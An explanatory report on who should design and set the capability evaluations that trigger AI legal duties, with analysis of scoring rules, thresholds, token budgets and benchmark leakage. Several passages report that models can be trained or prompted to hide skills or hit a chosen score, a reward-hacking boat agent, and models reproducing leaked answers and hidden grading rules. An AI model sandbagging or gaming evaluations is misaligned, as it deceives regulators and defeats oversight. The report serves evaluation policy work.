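# Who Specifies the Evaluations That Trigger AI Obligations

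## What a trigger test is and who can write one

Some AI laws and company policies impose duties that depend on what a model can do. If a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, the company that trained it may have to notify a government, guard the model more closely or delay its release. Finding out whether a model has such abilities requires an evaluation, in which someone gives it tasks and scores the results. Someone also has to decide beforehand which tasks count and what score triggers the duties. Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies and AI developers (the companies that train models, called "providers" in EU law) have each taken on part of that work. A 2026 bill in the US Congress would give another part to government-licensed private firms.

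A *trigger test* is an evaluation whose result decides whether a legal or policy obligation applies to a model or its developer. A *compliance test* is an evaluation that a developer must carry out because an obligation already applies. Both may use the same tasks and software, but errors have different consequences. A faulty trigger test exempts a dangerous model from every obligation at once or imposes obligations on a harmless one, whereas a faulty compliance test leaves a model subject to the rules but poorly examined.

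*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, contains a trigger test, or at least leaves room for one. It places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class, which carries heavier duties, if the model has "high impact capabilities" according to suitable tools and benchmarks. Article 55 contains a compliance test, which requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what this evaluation should contain, so companies have to define it.

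Plenty of government testing triggers no obligations. For example, a high score creates no duty in the voluntary programme that Defense One (2026) described at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The programme supplies blind test data and scores models on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### The decisions inside a test

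Suppose a law imposes duties on the developer of any model that solves at least 50% of a suite of 40 computer-security tasks. The duties apply at 20 solved tasks but not at 19, yet most of the test is still unwritten. The test's *specifier* is whoever decides the tasks, the protocol for running them, the scoring and the threshold.

"Computer security" might mean spotting a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, or carrying out a whole intrusion without help, and a model could be excellent at the first and very poor at the last. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before choosing tasks, and to measure its components separately. If the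 components are combined into a single score out of 40, strength in one can hide weakness in another.

If a test's tasks are public, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and their models will then score higher than they would on new tasks. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, whose questions developers never see, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good. A trigger test also needs most of its tasks to separate models near the score that triggers obligations, because tasks that every model solves, or that none solves, don't help a regulator tell models apart.

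*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, attempts and fine-tuning (extra training) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A specifier can change the result by changing the elicitation, even if the tasks stay the same. For example, commercial models refuse many hacking requests, so a tester who leaves the refusals on measures the safeguards along with the skill. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give the US government's testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

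Testers also need tasks to practise on. NAAIMES recommends tuning prompts on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a rule of thumb. In the invented suite of 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the score that settles the legal question, and one lucky solution would move that score by at least eight percentage points. A specifier who wants all 40 tasks to count has to write a second set for practice.

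Scoring involves choices that can change a model's result. Suppose a model always solves 12 of the 40 tasks, solves each of another 16 one time in four, and never solves the remaining 12. The table gives its expected score under three commonly used rules.

| Scoring rule | Expected tasks solved | Score | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 16 | 40% | No |
| Five attempts, any success counts | about 24 | about 60% | Yes |
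| Five attempts, a majority must succeed | about 14 | about 34% | No |

The model is the same in every row. The right rule depends on the danger the law is meant to address. An attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success, while an attacker who sets off an alarm at the first failure must succeed reliably.

The *threshold* is the score or finding at which the obligation begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value, and concedes that such rules are a poor fit because most risks rise gradually. A small test also adds statistical noise. If the 40 tasks stand in for a much larger class of security work, a model that solves 20 of them could have a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 65%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The specifier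 therefore has to say what a threshold of "50%" means. A regulator should wait for 27 solved tasks if it wants to be confident that the model has crossed the threshold, but act at 14 if it wants to be confident of not missing a model that has. The NAAIMES guidance, the most detailed that governments have jointly issued to testers, asks evaluators to report this uncertainty but does not cover the interpretation of results, including whether a result triggers an obligation.

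A threshold can also move without anyone changing it, unlike the invented 50%. The AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes turning the EU definition into a number by combining scores from many existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a compact measure of general capability.

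### Writing, running and deciding

Different bodies can write a test, run it and declare the result. Government AI testing institutes mostly run the tests. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and tests the leading companies' models before release, on a voluntary basis. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, whose published method for elicitation is a source for the NAAIMES guidance. A developer can also run a test that a government wrote, or the reverse.

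US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), separates the roles. Several departments jointly build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines which models are "covered frontier models", and developers choose whether to submit a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision goes to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

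Who declares the result of a test can matter more than who writes it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. Researchers called the outcome "null compliance," with few signs that any company was following the rule and no way to tell which ones had to.

Someone must also keep the test current. NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that anyone can trace a score to the exact test that produced it. The version of a trigger test can determine whether legal obligations apply, because a model might cross the threshold under version 1 but not under version 2. Raising the threshold may not be enough to keep a test current. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The government repeatedly raised the figure as ordinary computers got faster, until the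 unit of measurement itself became useless, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI.

The last decision is which duties follow from a positive result. Testers can measure a capability only once there is a trained model, so a law cannot use a trigger test to impose duties on the training run that produced the model. It can impose them on the model's release, on security or on the next training run.

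Most laws so far avoid nearly all of these decisions by using a *compute threshold*, a trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They use this number because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders may be able to check it, whereas capabilities are hard to measure. Pressure to add capability tests grew as better algorithms produced strong models from less computation and as developers shifted computation from training to answering. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply.

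### Five possible specifiers

A legislature can write the test into the statute. California's came fairly close in May 2024, when the state Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered both models above 10^26 operations and any model one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size on commonly used benchmarks. The bill did not name the benchmarks. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the final version replaced the capability clause with a $100 million cost figure, but the governor vetoed it.

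A regulator works under a statute that states the aim and leaves the detail to officials. The clearest case is the European Commission, whose EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Act sets a compute figure of 10^25 operations, which *Recital 111* calls an "initial threshold". The Act also empowers the Commission to change the figure and add benchmarks by *delegated act*, a rule by which the Commission amends or supplements parts of an EU law unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

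Standards bodies are organisations in which experts, many of them from industry, agree on technical methods. In Europe the relevant one is CEN-CENELEC, a pair of associations that write standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* of this kind is legally presumed to comply with the law. NIST is not a private standards body, but it drafts material for such bodies to take up. In its outline of a proposed standard on testing, NIST cautions that evaluation results will often show "tendencies or likelihoods rather than definite measures". Such results are awkward to use in a test that must give a yes or no answer.

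The developer can write its own test and be held accountable for it afterwards. Several companies already publish a *developer framework*, a policy naming the capabilities that trigger the company's own safeguards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the think tank AEI, describes how California, New York and Illinois have built laws around these documents. Roughly, the state requires the company to publish its commitments and keep them, while the company decides what to test for and what score is alarming.

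A *licensed verifier* is a private body that the government authorises to assess developers with methods the government has approved. No country named here has one yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill mentioned at the start, would have each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a Commerce Department official would license those whose plans were adequate. These verifiers would write compliance tests, because the bill uses computing power, revenue and spending to determine which developers need a verifier. But a legislature could also have them write a trigger test.

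Applied to the invented suite, the five arrangements would divide the decisions roughly as follows.

| Specifier | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The aim ("computer-security capability"), perhaps the 50% figure, and the duties that follow | The 40 tasks, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the handling of statistical error |
| Regulator | The tasks, the protocol, the scoring and the 50% figure, with a procedure for revising them | The duties, which the statute already contains; possibly the running of the test, which an institute could do |
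| Standards body | How to prompt the model, count attempts, score answers and keep records | Whether 50% is the right line, who declares the result, what follows |
| Developer, with later review | All 40 tasks, the elicitation, the scoring and the threshold, for its own models | Whether a rival's "50%" means the same thing; whether reviewers will accept the choices |
| Licensed verifier | The tasks and methods in its approved plan | Whether another verifier's 40 tasks are equally hard; the level of risk the government will accept |

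A law can assign different decisions to different parties. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would set the compute figure, large developers would choose the risk thresholds for their own models, and verifiers would supply the methods for judging whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate.

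## Theoretical arguments for and against each author of the tests

Most of the academic debate over who should write AI rules concerns safety duties in general. Trigger tests are a special case because a company that writes its own test decides whether it is regulated at all, while a company that writes its own safety procedures is still regulated. Some arguments that make sense for safety procedures must therefore be adapted before they apply to trigger tests.

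### Expertise, speed and legal certainty

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of writing a requirement. A 70 mph limit on a motorway is a rule, because the lawmaker has already decided how fast is too fast. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, because drivers must work out what it demands and a regulator judges them afterwards. Rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty about what is required, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, and lawmakers can write them before anyone knows what good behaviour looks like, but they leave room for arbitrary decisions. Most real requirements fall in between, often combining a vague statute with a precise lower-level standard.

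In the paper, the choice of who should supply the precise part depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the details will need revising, whose incentives match the law's purpose, and whether anyone can supervise the body chosen. The paper concludes that legislators, regulators and standards bodies are all poorly placed to write policies that set capability thresholds. Most of the expertise is inside AI companies, which also hold private information about their models, and the details may need to change faster than public procedures allow. The paper therefore recommends that the law require developers to have such a policy, and that regulators oversee what developers write while building their own expertise. The rules can become more specific later.

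This is the best case for having the developer specify the tests, and the paper states the assumptions it depends on. These are that regulators have limited expertise, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is doubtful for capability tests. An official with modest skills could probably spot that a 40-task suite contains only tasks that are far too hard. Weak elicitation is much harder to spot, because the only convincing way to show that better prompting would have raised a score is to find the better prompt, which takes about as much skill as running the test properly.

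The recommendation also has a gap when applied to trigger tests. A threshold written by a developer can determine when that company's safeguards begin, but the law needs a separate criterion to determine which developers must write thresholds in the first place.

The expertise argument may weaken with time. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less expertise than industry and would move from principles to detailed rules. If a government hired enough good testers, it would have much less reason to leave the work to companies.

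Legal certainty is a reason for a legislature or regulator to publish a fixed number, since a developer planning a release wants to know which duties will apply before it spends the money. To know that, the developer must be able to predict its own result. It can estimate its training compute quite well, but it will be much less sure whether its model will solve 19 tasks or 20, and it may have no idea how the model will do on a held-out test. A capability trigger therefore loses much of the certainty that is supposed to justify having a rule.

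### Tests that stop serving their purpose

Lawmakers often regulate something easy to observe in place of the thing they care about. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock examine what happens when the substitute fails. They borrow the idea from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, which was easier to program. The agent stopped racing and drove in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats.

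The researchers' real aim (winning the race) was the "ideal specification", the reward for points was the "design specification", and the circling was the "revealed specification". In law, these correspond to a rule's purpose, its text, and its effect once courts and officials apply it. A rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy for its purpose and its effect fails to serve that purpose.

Some rules cover too little and others too much. A 1992 US law put a royalty on digital music recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the player because it copied files from a hard drive. Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

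A score of 20 out of 40 is also a proxy, though a closer one than training compute. A test suite containing only attacks on office networks would miss a model that excels at breaking into phones. A suite that mainly tested the ability to find security flaws might trigger obligations for a model used mostly by defenders.

The article's remedies are to use fewer substitutes, state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule periodically and update it fast. The need for speed favours a regulator over a legislature, provided the regulator has the legal power to act. US agencies must normally publish a proposal, take comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule. But after Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fall just outside the 2022 export controls, the Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2023, waived the 30-day wait and had the rule in force within a week. Winter and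 Bullock warn that many such shortcuts are narrow or open to legal challenge. A threshold that can change in a week also reduces legal certainty, leaving developers little to plan around.

Revising a threshold quickly also does not help if the measure itself is bad. Raising the 1990s export limit on supercomputers no longer helped once buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A specifier that is allowed to change the threshold but not the tasks could face the same problem.

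### Who may draw the line

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic describe two faults in current AI governance. One is the "technical deficit", a lack of technical detail about what AI systems must do. Canada's toy regulations contain this kind of detail. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Western AI laws contain little such detail, and governments hope that standards bodies will supply it.

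This leads to the "democratic deficit", in which private bodies that answer to no electorate make political choices. People disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm unfair, and Hadfield and Clark argue that engineers should not settle the question for them. The safety standards that a private institute wrote for steam boilers in 1836 were uncontroversial because everyone shared the goal of preventing explosions.

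A capability test looks more like the boiler than the hiring algorithm, because whether a model can write a working exploit is a factual question. The political choice lies mainly in the threshold. Engineering can't determine whether a regulator should act at 14 solved tasks or wait for 27, because that depends on whether acting too early is worse than acting too late. This suggests that elected or accountable officials should set the threshold and technical people should design the tasks.

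Setting the threshold can be only partly separated from writing the tests. If someone replaces ten hard tasks with ten easy ones, a 50% threshold becomes much stricter, even though the number stays the same. Democratic control of the threshold therefore requires some control over the difficulty of the tasks.

China offers a partial counterexample to the technical deficit, because a state-backed body there wrote an AI test with numerical requirements. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that sets minimum sizes for the banks of test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark say that nobody knows how the standard affects the quality of the systems.

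They propose a *regulatory market*. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and each company must hire one. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the threat of losing their licence is supposed to keep their standards up. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act are similar. In theory the market fixes both deficits, because officials choose the goals and people with commercial incentives invent the methods.

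That works best when the government can count the outcome, as it can with car crashes. Terrorist attacks with AI-designed pathogens are too rare for this, so in Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example an expert group must instead judge whether the private firms' tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help attackers. The group needs much the same expertise that governments were assumed to lack, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to acquire more of it.

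The two also worry that there may be too few AI companies to support competing regulators, and that the regulators may help their customers cheat. They cite the credit-rating agencies before 2008 as a warning. Using such a market for trigger tests would also tempt a developer to choose the verifier on whose tasks its model scores 19.

### Conflict of interest, capture and gaming

In most industries, experts first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI companies instead publish evaluations without any agreed standard and then present them as if they were standards. A formal standard gets its authority from the procedure used to set it. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and a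 process for dealing with objections. A company can release a benchmark without any such procedure, and there are so many benchmarks that it can pick whichever suits it.

Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and want the public and experts on the relevant harms to have a say. But they don't think this would be enough, because making evaluations look more like standards could hide the political choices even more. Hadfield and Clark object to private bodies making these choices at all, so they doubt that opening up the committees can solve the problem.

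The criticism is about authority, not the quality of the companies' tests. A developer's cyber test suite might well be the most accurate in existence, but it would still be a poor trigger test if the developer could quietly change it or if nobody else could check it.

Much of Abdu and Jacobs' evidence concerns evaluation as marketing, where a company wants its product to score well. In a trigger test, the company has reason to want a low score, because a high one could bring legal duties. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites research showing that developers can prompt or train a model to hide particular skills or to hit a chosen score. If the test tasks are public, a developer could train its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills intact.

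A developer can game a test without reporting a dishonest result. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in Earth orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Soviet Union responded with a missile that stayed within the treaty because it entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. A developer could similarly release a model that solves 19 tasks and separately sell a tool that raises the number to 25.

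These worries are a reason to have an independent body write held-out tests. Such tests depend on the body receiving the real model, with enough access to catch deliberate failure. They also conflict with the open procedure that Abdu and Jacobs want, because the public can't comment on tasks it can't see. One compromise would be to debate the abilities tested, the difficulty and the scoring in public but keep the tasks secret.

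Industry can capture the independent body as well. Big companies can pay staff to sit on standards committees full-time, which small firms and charities can rarely afford. Regulators depend on industry for information and move in the same professional circles. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to prefer whichever specifier depends least on developers for money, staff and access. A public institute with its own budget is fairly independent in these respects, unless it can only test models that companies choose to hand over.

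### The criteria applied to the 40 tasks

Thurnherr and colleagues try to match each evaluation with the right builder, and they compare four routes:

- A government institute can build the evaluation itself, which gives security and independence but uses a lot of public resources.
- It can build one jointly with contractors, who bring specialist knowledge but take effort to coordinate.
- Governments or AI companies can fund outside groups to work independently, which encourages experiments but weakens quality control.
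- AI companies can build evaluations themselves, which is cheap and expert but leaves them with a conflict of interest.

The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among them, but its numbered lists contain eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies those eight to the invented computer-security suite.

| Criterion | In the 40-task suite | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
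| Expertise in the risk | Realistic tasks take skilled hackers, who work in government, security firms and AI companies | Nobody in particular |
| Sensitive information | Tasks built on unpublished software flaws must stay secret; tasks built on known flaws need not | A government institute, for the secret tasks |
| Urgency | Criminals could misuse a capable model soon after its release | Whoever is fastest, probably a developer |
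| Incentive to prevent the harm | Victims bear most of the cost of an intrusion, while the developer bears the cost of the duties | A public body |
| Access to the model | Testing without refusals requires a special version | The developer, or an institute with guaranteed access |
| Cost | The specifier pays for 40 tasks, a practice set, and replacements when tasks leak | A developer or a well-funded institute |
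| Expertise in the method | Good elicitation takes experience with the particular model | The developer |
| Verifiability | Outsiders can check that a task is solvable, but not easily that the elicitation was good enough | A public body, where checking is hard |

The memo says that speed matters more when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, and that independence matters more when the harm would be severe. A model that can carry out whole intrusions may meet both conditions. Speed and independence would then both matter more, but the fastest test builder and the most independent one are probably different people.

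The memo's solution is to ask whether a public body would notice if a self-interested builder produced a test that didn't work, and how long that would take. The chances of noticing flaws in the tasks themselves are fairly good, since an institute could pay security professionals to attempt all 40. Poor elicitation is harder to notice, because if a model could solve 24 tasks but the developer's prompting gets it to solve only 16, the first clear sign of error may be a real break-in.

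Thurnherr and colleagues consider a similar cyber case, in which the tests need little special access to the model. They recommend funding several outside groups to build the tests, and perhaps requiring companies to build some verifiable ones too. The 40-task suite needs deeper access, so it is somewhat closer to their hardest example, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. They assign that test to government institutes because it requires classified information and extensive access.

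The eight criteria are for judging who can build a sound test and has the right incentives to do so. A builder might satisfy all of them without any authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, so the criteria don't determine who should choose the 50% threshold.

### Regulators, private governance and rules for companies

In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues for a regulator that writes binding standards. The arguments about democratic authority, conflicts of interest and legal certainty support this approach. For it to work, the regulator must be able to hire people who understand the models, revise tests without years of procedure, and resist the companies it oversees. If it lacks any of these abilities, binding standards could make a bad test compulsory.

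Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The scheme needs no test to decide which developers it covers, because developers opt in. But it relies on them fearing lawsuits enough to join, and a reckless company with little to lose in court could stay out.

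Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have also proposed regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. A law might cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, so nobody would have to run 40 tasks to find out whether it applied. Financial accounts are harder to manipulate than test scores, and the duties could cover training and internal use, before there was a finished model to test. If the proposal works, there would be little need to decide who should write the trigger test.

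However, company size is also a substitute, and it can fail in the same ways as the others. A size threshold would cover a rich company with harmless models and miss a small one with a dangerous model. The second problem grows as capable models get cheaper to train. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition task fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. A regulator might also want stricter security for the one model in a company's range that can carry out an intrusion, and would need a capability test to identify it.

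*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) raises a broader objection, recommending that regulation target uses and impacts rather than technical features, and use technical proxies sparingly. This approach suits hiring software, because the law can be enforced against the employer who uses it. It works less well when the user is a criminal who is already breaking the law, so the developer may be the only party able to take precautions.

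The objections do not rule out combining a spending threshold with a capability test. Bommasani and colleagues treat training compute as a first filter, as does *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and a spending figure could serve the same purpose. It would be an easy way to determine which companies have to submit models, and a capability test would then determine which of those models carry the heavier duties. The specifier would have far fewer models to test, but would still have to choose the 40 tasks.

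## Experiments on how the choice of protocol changes a test result

Researchers can measure how much a specifier's choices matter by running the same model under different protocols. The protocol makes almost no difference on some tests but changes the score by more than ten percentage points on others. A ten-point increase would take a model from 18 solved tasks out of 40 to 22, moving it across a 50% threshold.

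### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. Tokens cost money, so testers cap how many a model may use on each task, and a low score can mean that the model ran out before it finished. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, raised the caps well above their usual levels. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, researchers told the model after each answer whether it was correct.

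| Benchmark | Subject | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
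| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath subset had only twelve tasks. The two software benchmarks already had high token caps, which may explain why raising them had so little effect. HealthBench had a low cap, but extra tokens still didn't help.

The results most relevant to a computer-security trigger come from 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a specifier has no plateau at which to set the token cap. Whoever sets the cap is therefore also partly setting the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a cap that was adequate for one generation can understate what the next can do.

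A larger token budget doesn't always improve results on security tasks. In an earlier exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models achieved nearly all their successes within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling the budget added almost no further successes.

Caps that are too low can do more damage. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that one model scored 88.0% with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 77.3% with 16,000 and 60.2% with 8,000. The researchers cut off the same set of outputs at different lengths, so the limit alone produced the 28-point range. A tester can look for the cap above which more tokens no longer change the results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, while in another experiment the results at 1,024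 and 4,096 tokens were almost identical.

In the UK study, letting a model submit again after its first answer also raised scores, by 6.4 points (FrontierMath) to 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). These figures count a task as solved if any submission was correct. That is generous for exam questions, since a real user might not know which answer to believe, but more reasonable for hacking, where an intruder usually knows whether the break-in worked.

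Suppose a model has a 45% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks in the invented suite. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 45%. With two independent attempts, the chance of failing both is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, so the expected score rises to about 70%, or 28 tasks. The model would probably fall below the threshold with one attempt per task but would almost certainly cross it with two.

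That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the model and that failing a task once doesn't change its chance of solving it on the next attempt. Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. If the model always solves the same 18 tasks and always fails the other 22, a second attempt leaves the score at 45%. The model in the earlier table of scoring rules, which solves some tasks every time and others only occasionally, would go from 40% to 47.5%. The average score alone isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a specifier can't convert a one-attempt threshold into a two-attempt threshold unless someone runs the second attempt.

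The specifier also has to say whether extra attempts come with extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that together had the same token budget. The ten short attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but raised it on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

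All of these results came from one simple, general-purpose agent program (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results). The study didn't try to find the best program for each benchmark, and it presents its scores as a lower bound. El Filali and Bedar warn that even differences in spacing, or in the marker that opens a prompt, can greatly change some models' scores.

### Luck and small task sets

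Even with the protocol fixed, a model can cross the threshold by luck. The model with a 45% chance of solving each task has about a 32% chance of solving at least 20 of 40. This probability is the sum, for k from 20 to 40, of C(40, k) × 0.45^k × 0.55^(40−k), where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 40. With 400 tasks, the same model would need to solve at least 200, and the probability falls to about 2.5%.

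These figures also assume that the tasks are independent of each other. Suppose the 40 tasks consist of ten groups of four, with each group built around a different piece of software, and the model either solves a whole group or fails it. The suite then contains only ten independent observations, and the chance of reaching 50% by luck rises from 32% to about 50%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that related questions are common in AI benchmarks, and that the usual formula for error bars is unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It recommends other methods, including Bayesian intervals, that are more reliable for small samples, although they can't remove the uncertainty.

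Running each task several times takes less work than writing 360 new ones. If the tester runs all 40 tasks five times and averages the results, the 45% model's chance of reaching the threshold drops to about 9%, assuming the runs are independent. But repetition can't show whether the 40 tasks are a fair sample of computer-security work, which would take more tasks or better-chosen ones.

Few benchmark designers address this problem. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

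### Whether the tasks measure the right thing

In the same review, just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most of these benchmarks are academic and do not test for dangerous capabilities, but a legislature or regulator that wanted to adopt an existing benchmark would be choosing largely from this group.

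Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often ranked the models quite differently. One popular test of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Among capability benchmarks, rankings agreed about as well across labels such as "knowledge" and "reasoning" as within them.

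If this holds for computer security, a test meant to measure cyber skills might mostly measure a model's general capability. The study can't settle that because it excluded multi-step tasks, which include most realistic hacking.

The finding about safety labels matters for a proposal made to the European Commission's research centre. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) suggests classifying models with a double trigger that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour. Only models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses would undergo the more expensive safety tests. This is sensible because a capable model isn't necessarily dangerous. But if two safety benchmarks with the same name rank models differently, the choice between them could determine which companies face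 stricter obligations. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are still immature and calls for standardisation.

Individual tasks can also be broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after three engineers had checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some automatic checks rejected correct repairs because they required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned.

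That is about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if all the unexamined ones were sound. The same share of a 40-task suite would be about seven tasks. If those seven were impossible, a model would need to solve 20 of the remaining 33, or 61%, to reach the law's 50% threshold.

### Leaked questions

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified contained broken tasks, which lower scores, and leaked questions, which usually raise them. Every leading model it probed, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce the official fix or specific wording for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It had used such tests to track progress under its Preparedness Framework.

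Leaks of test questions got worse in late 2026, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026). The researchers gave four publicly available base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few sample questions and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in one coding benchmark, including a spelling mistake in the original. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of the questions without seeing them first. Two of the other models lost less than two points.

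The paper also tested two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. Results from another benchmark are stronger evidence of a leak. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced hidden grading rules that were missing from its instructions, while the previous version did so on one.

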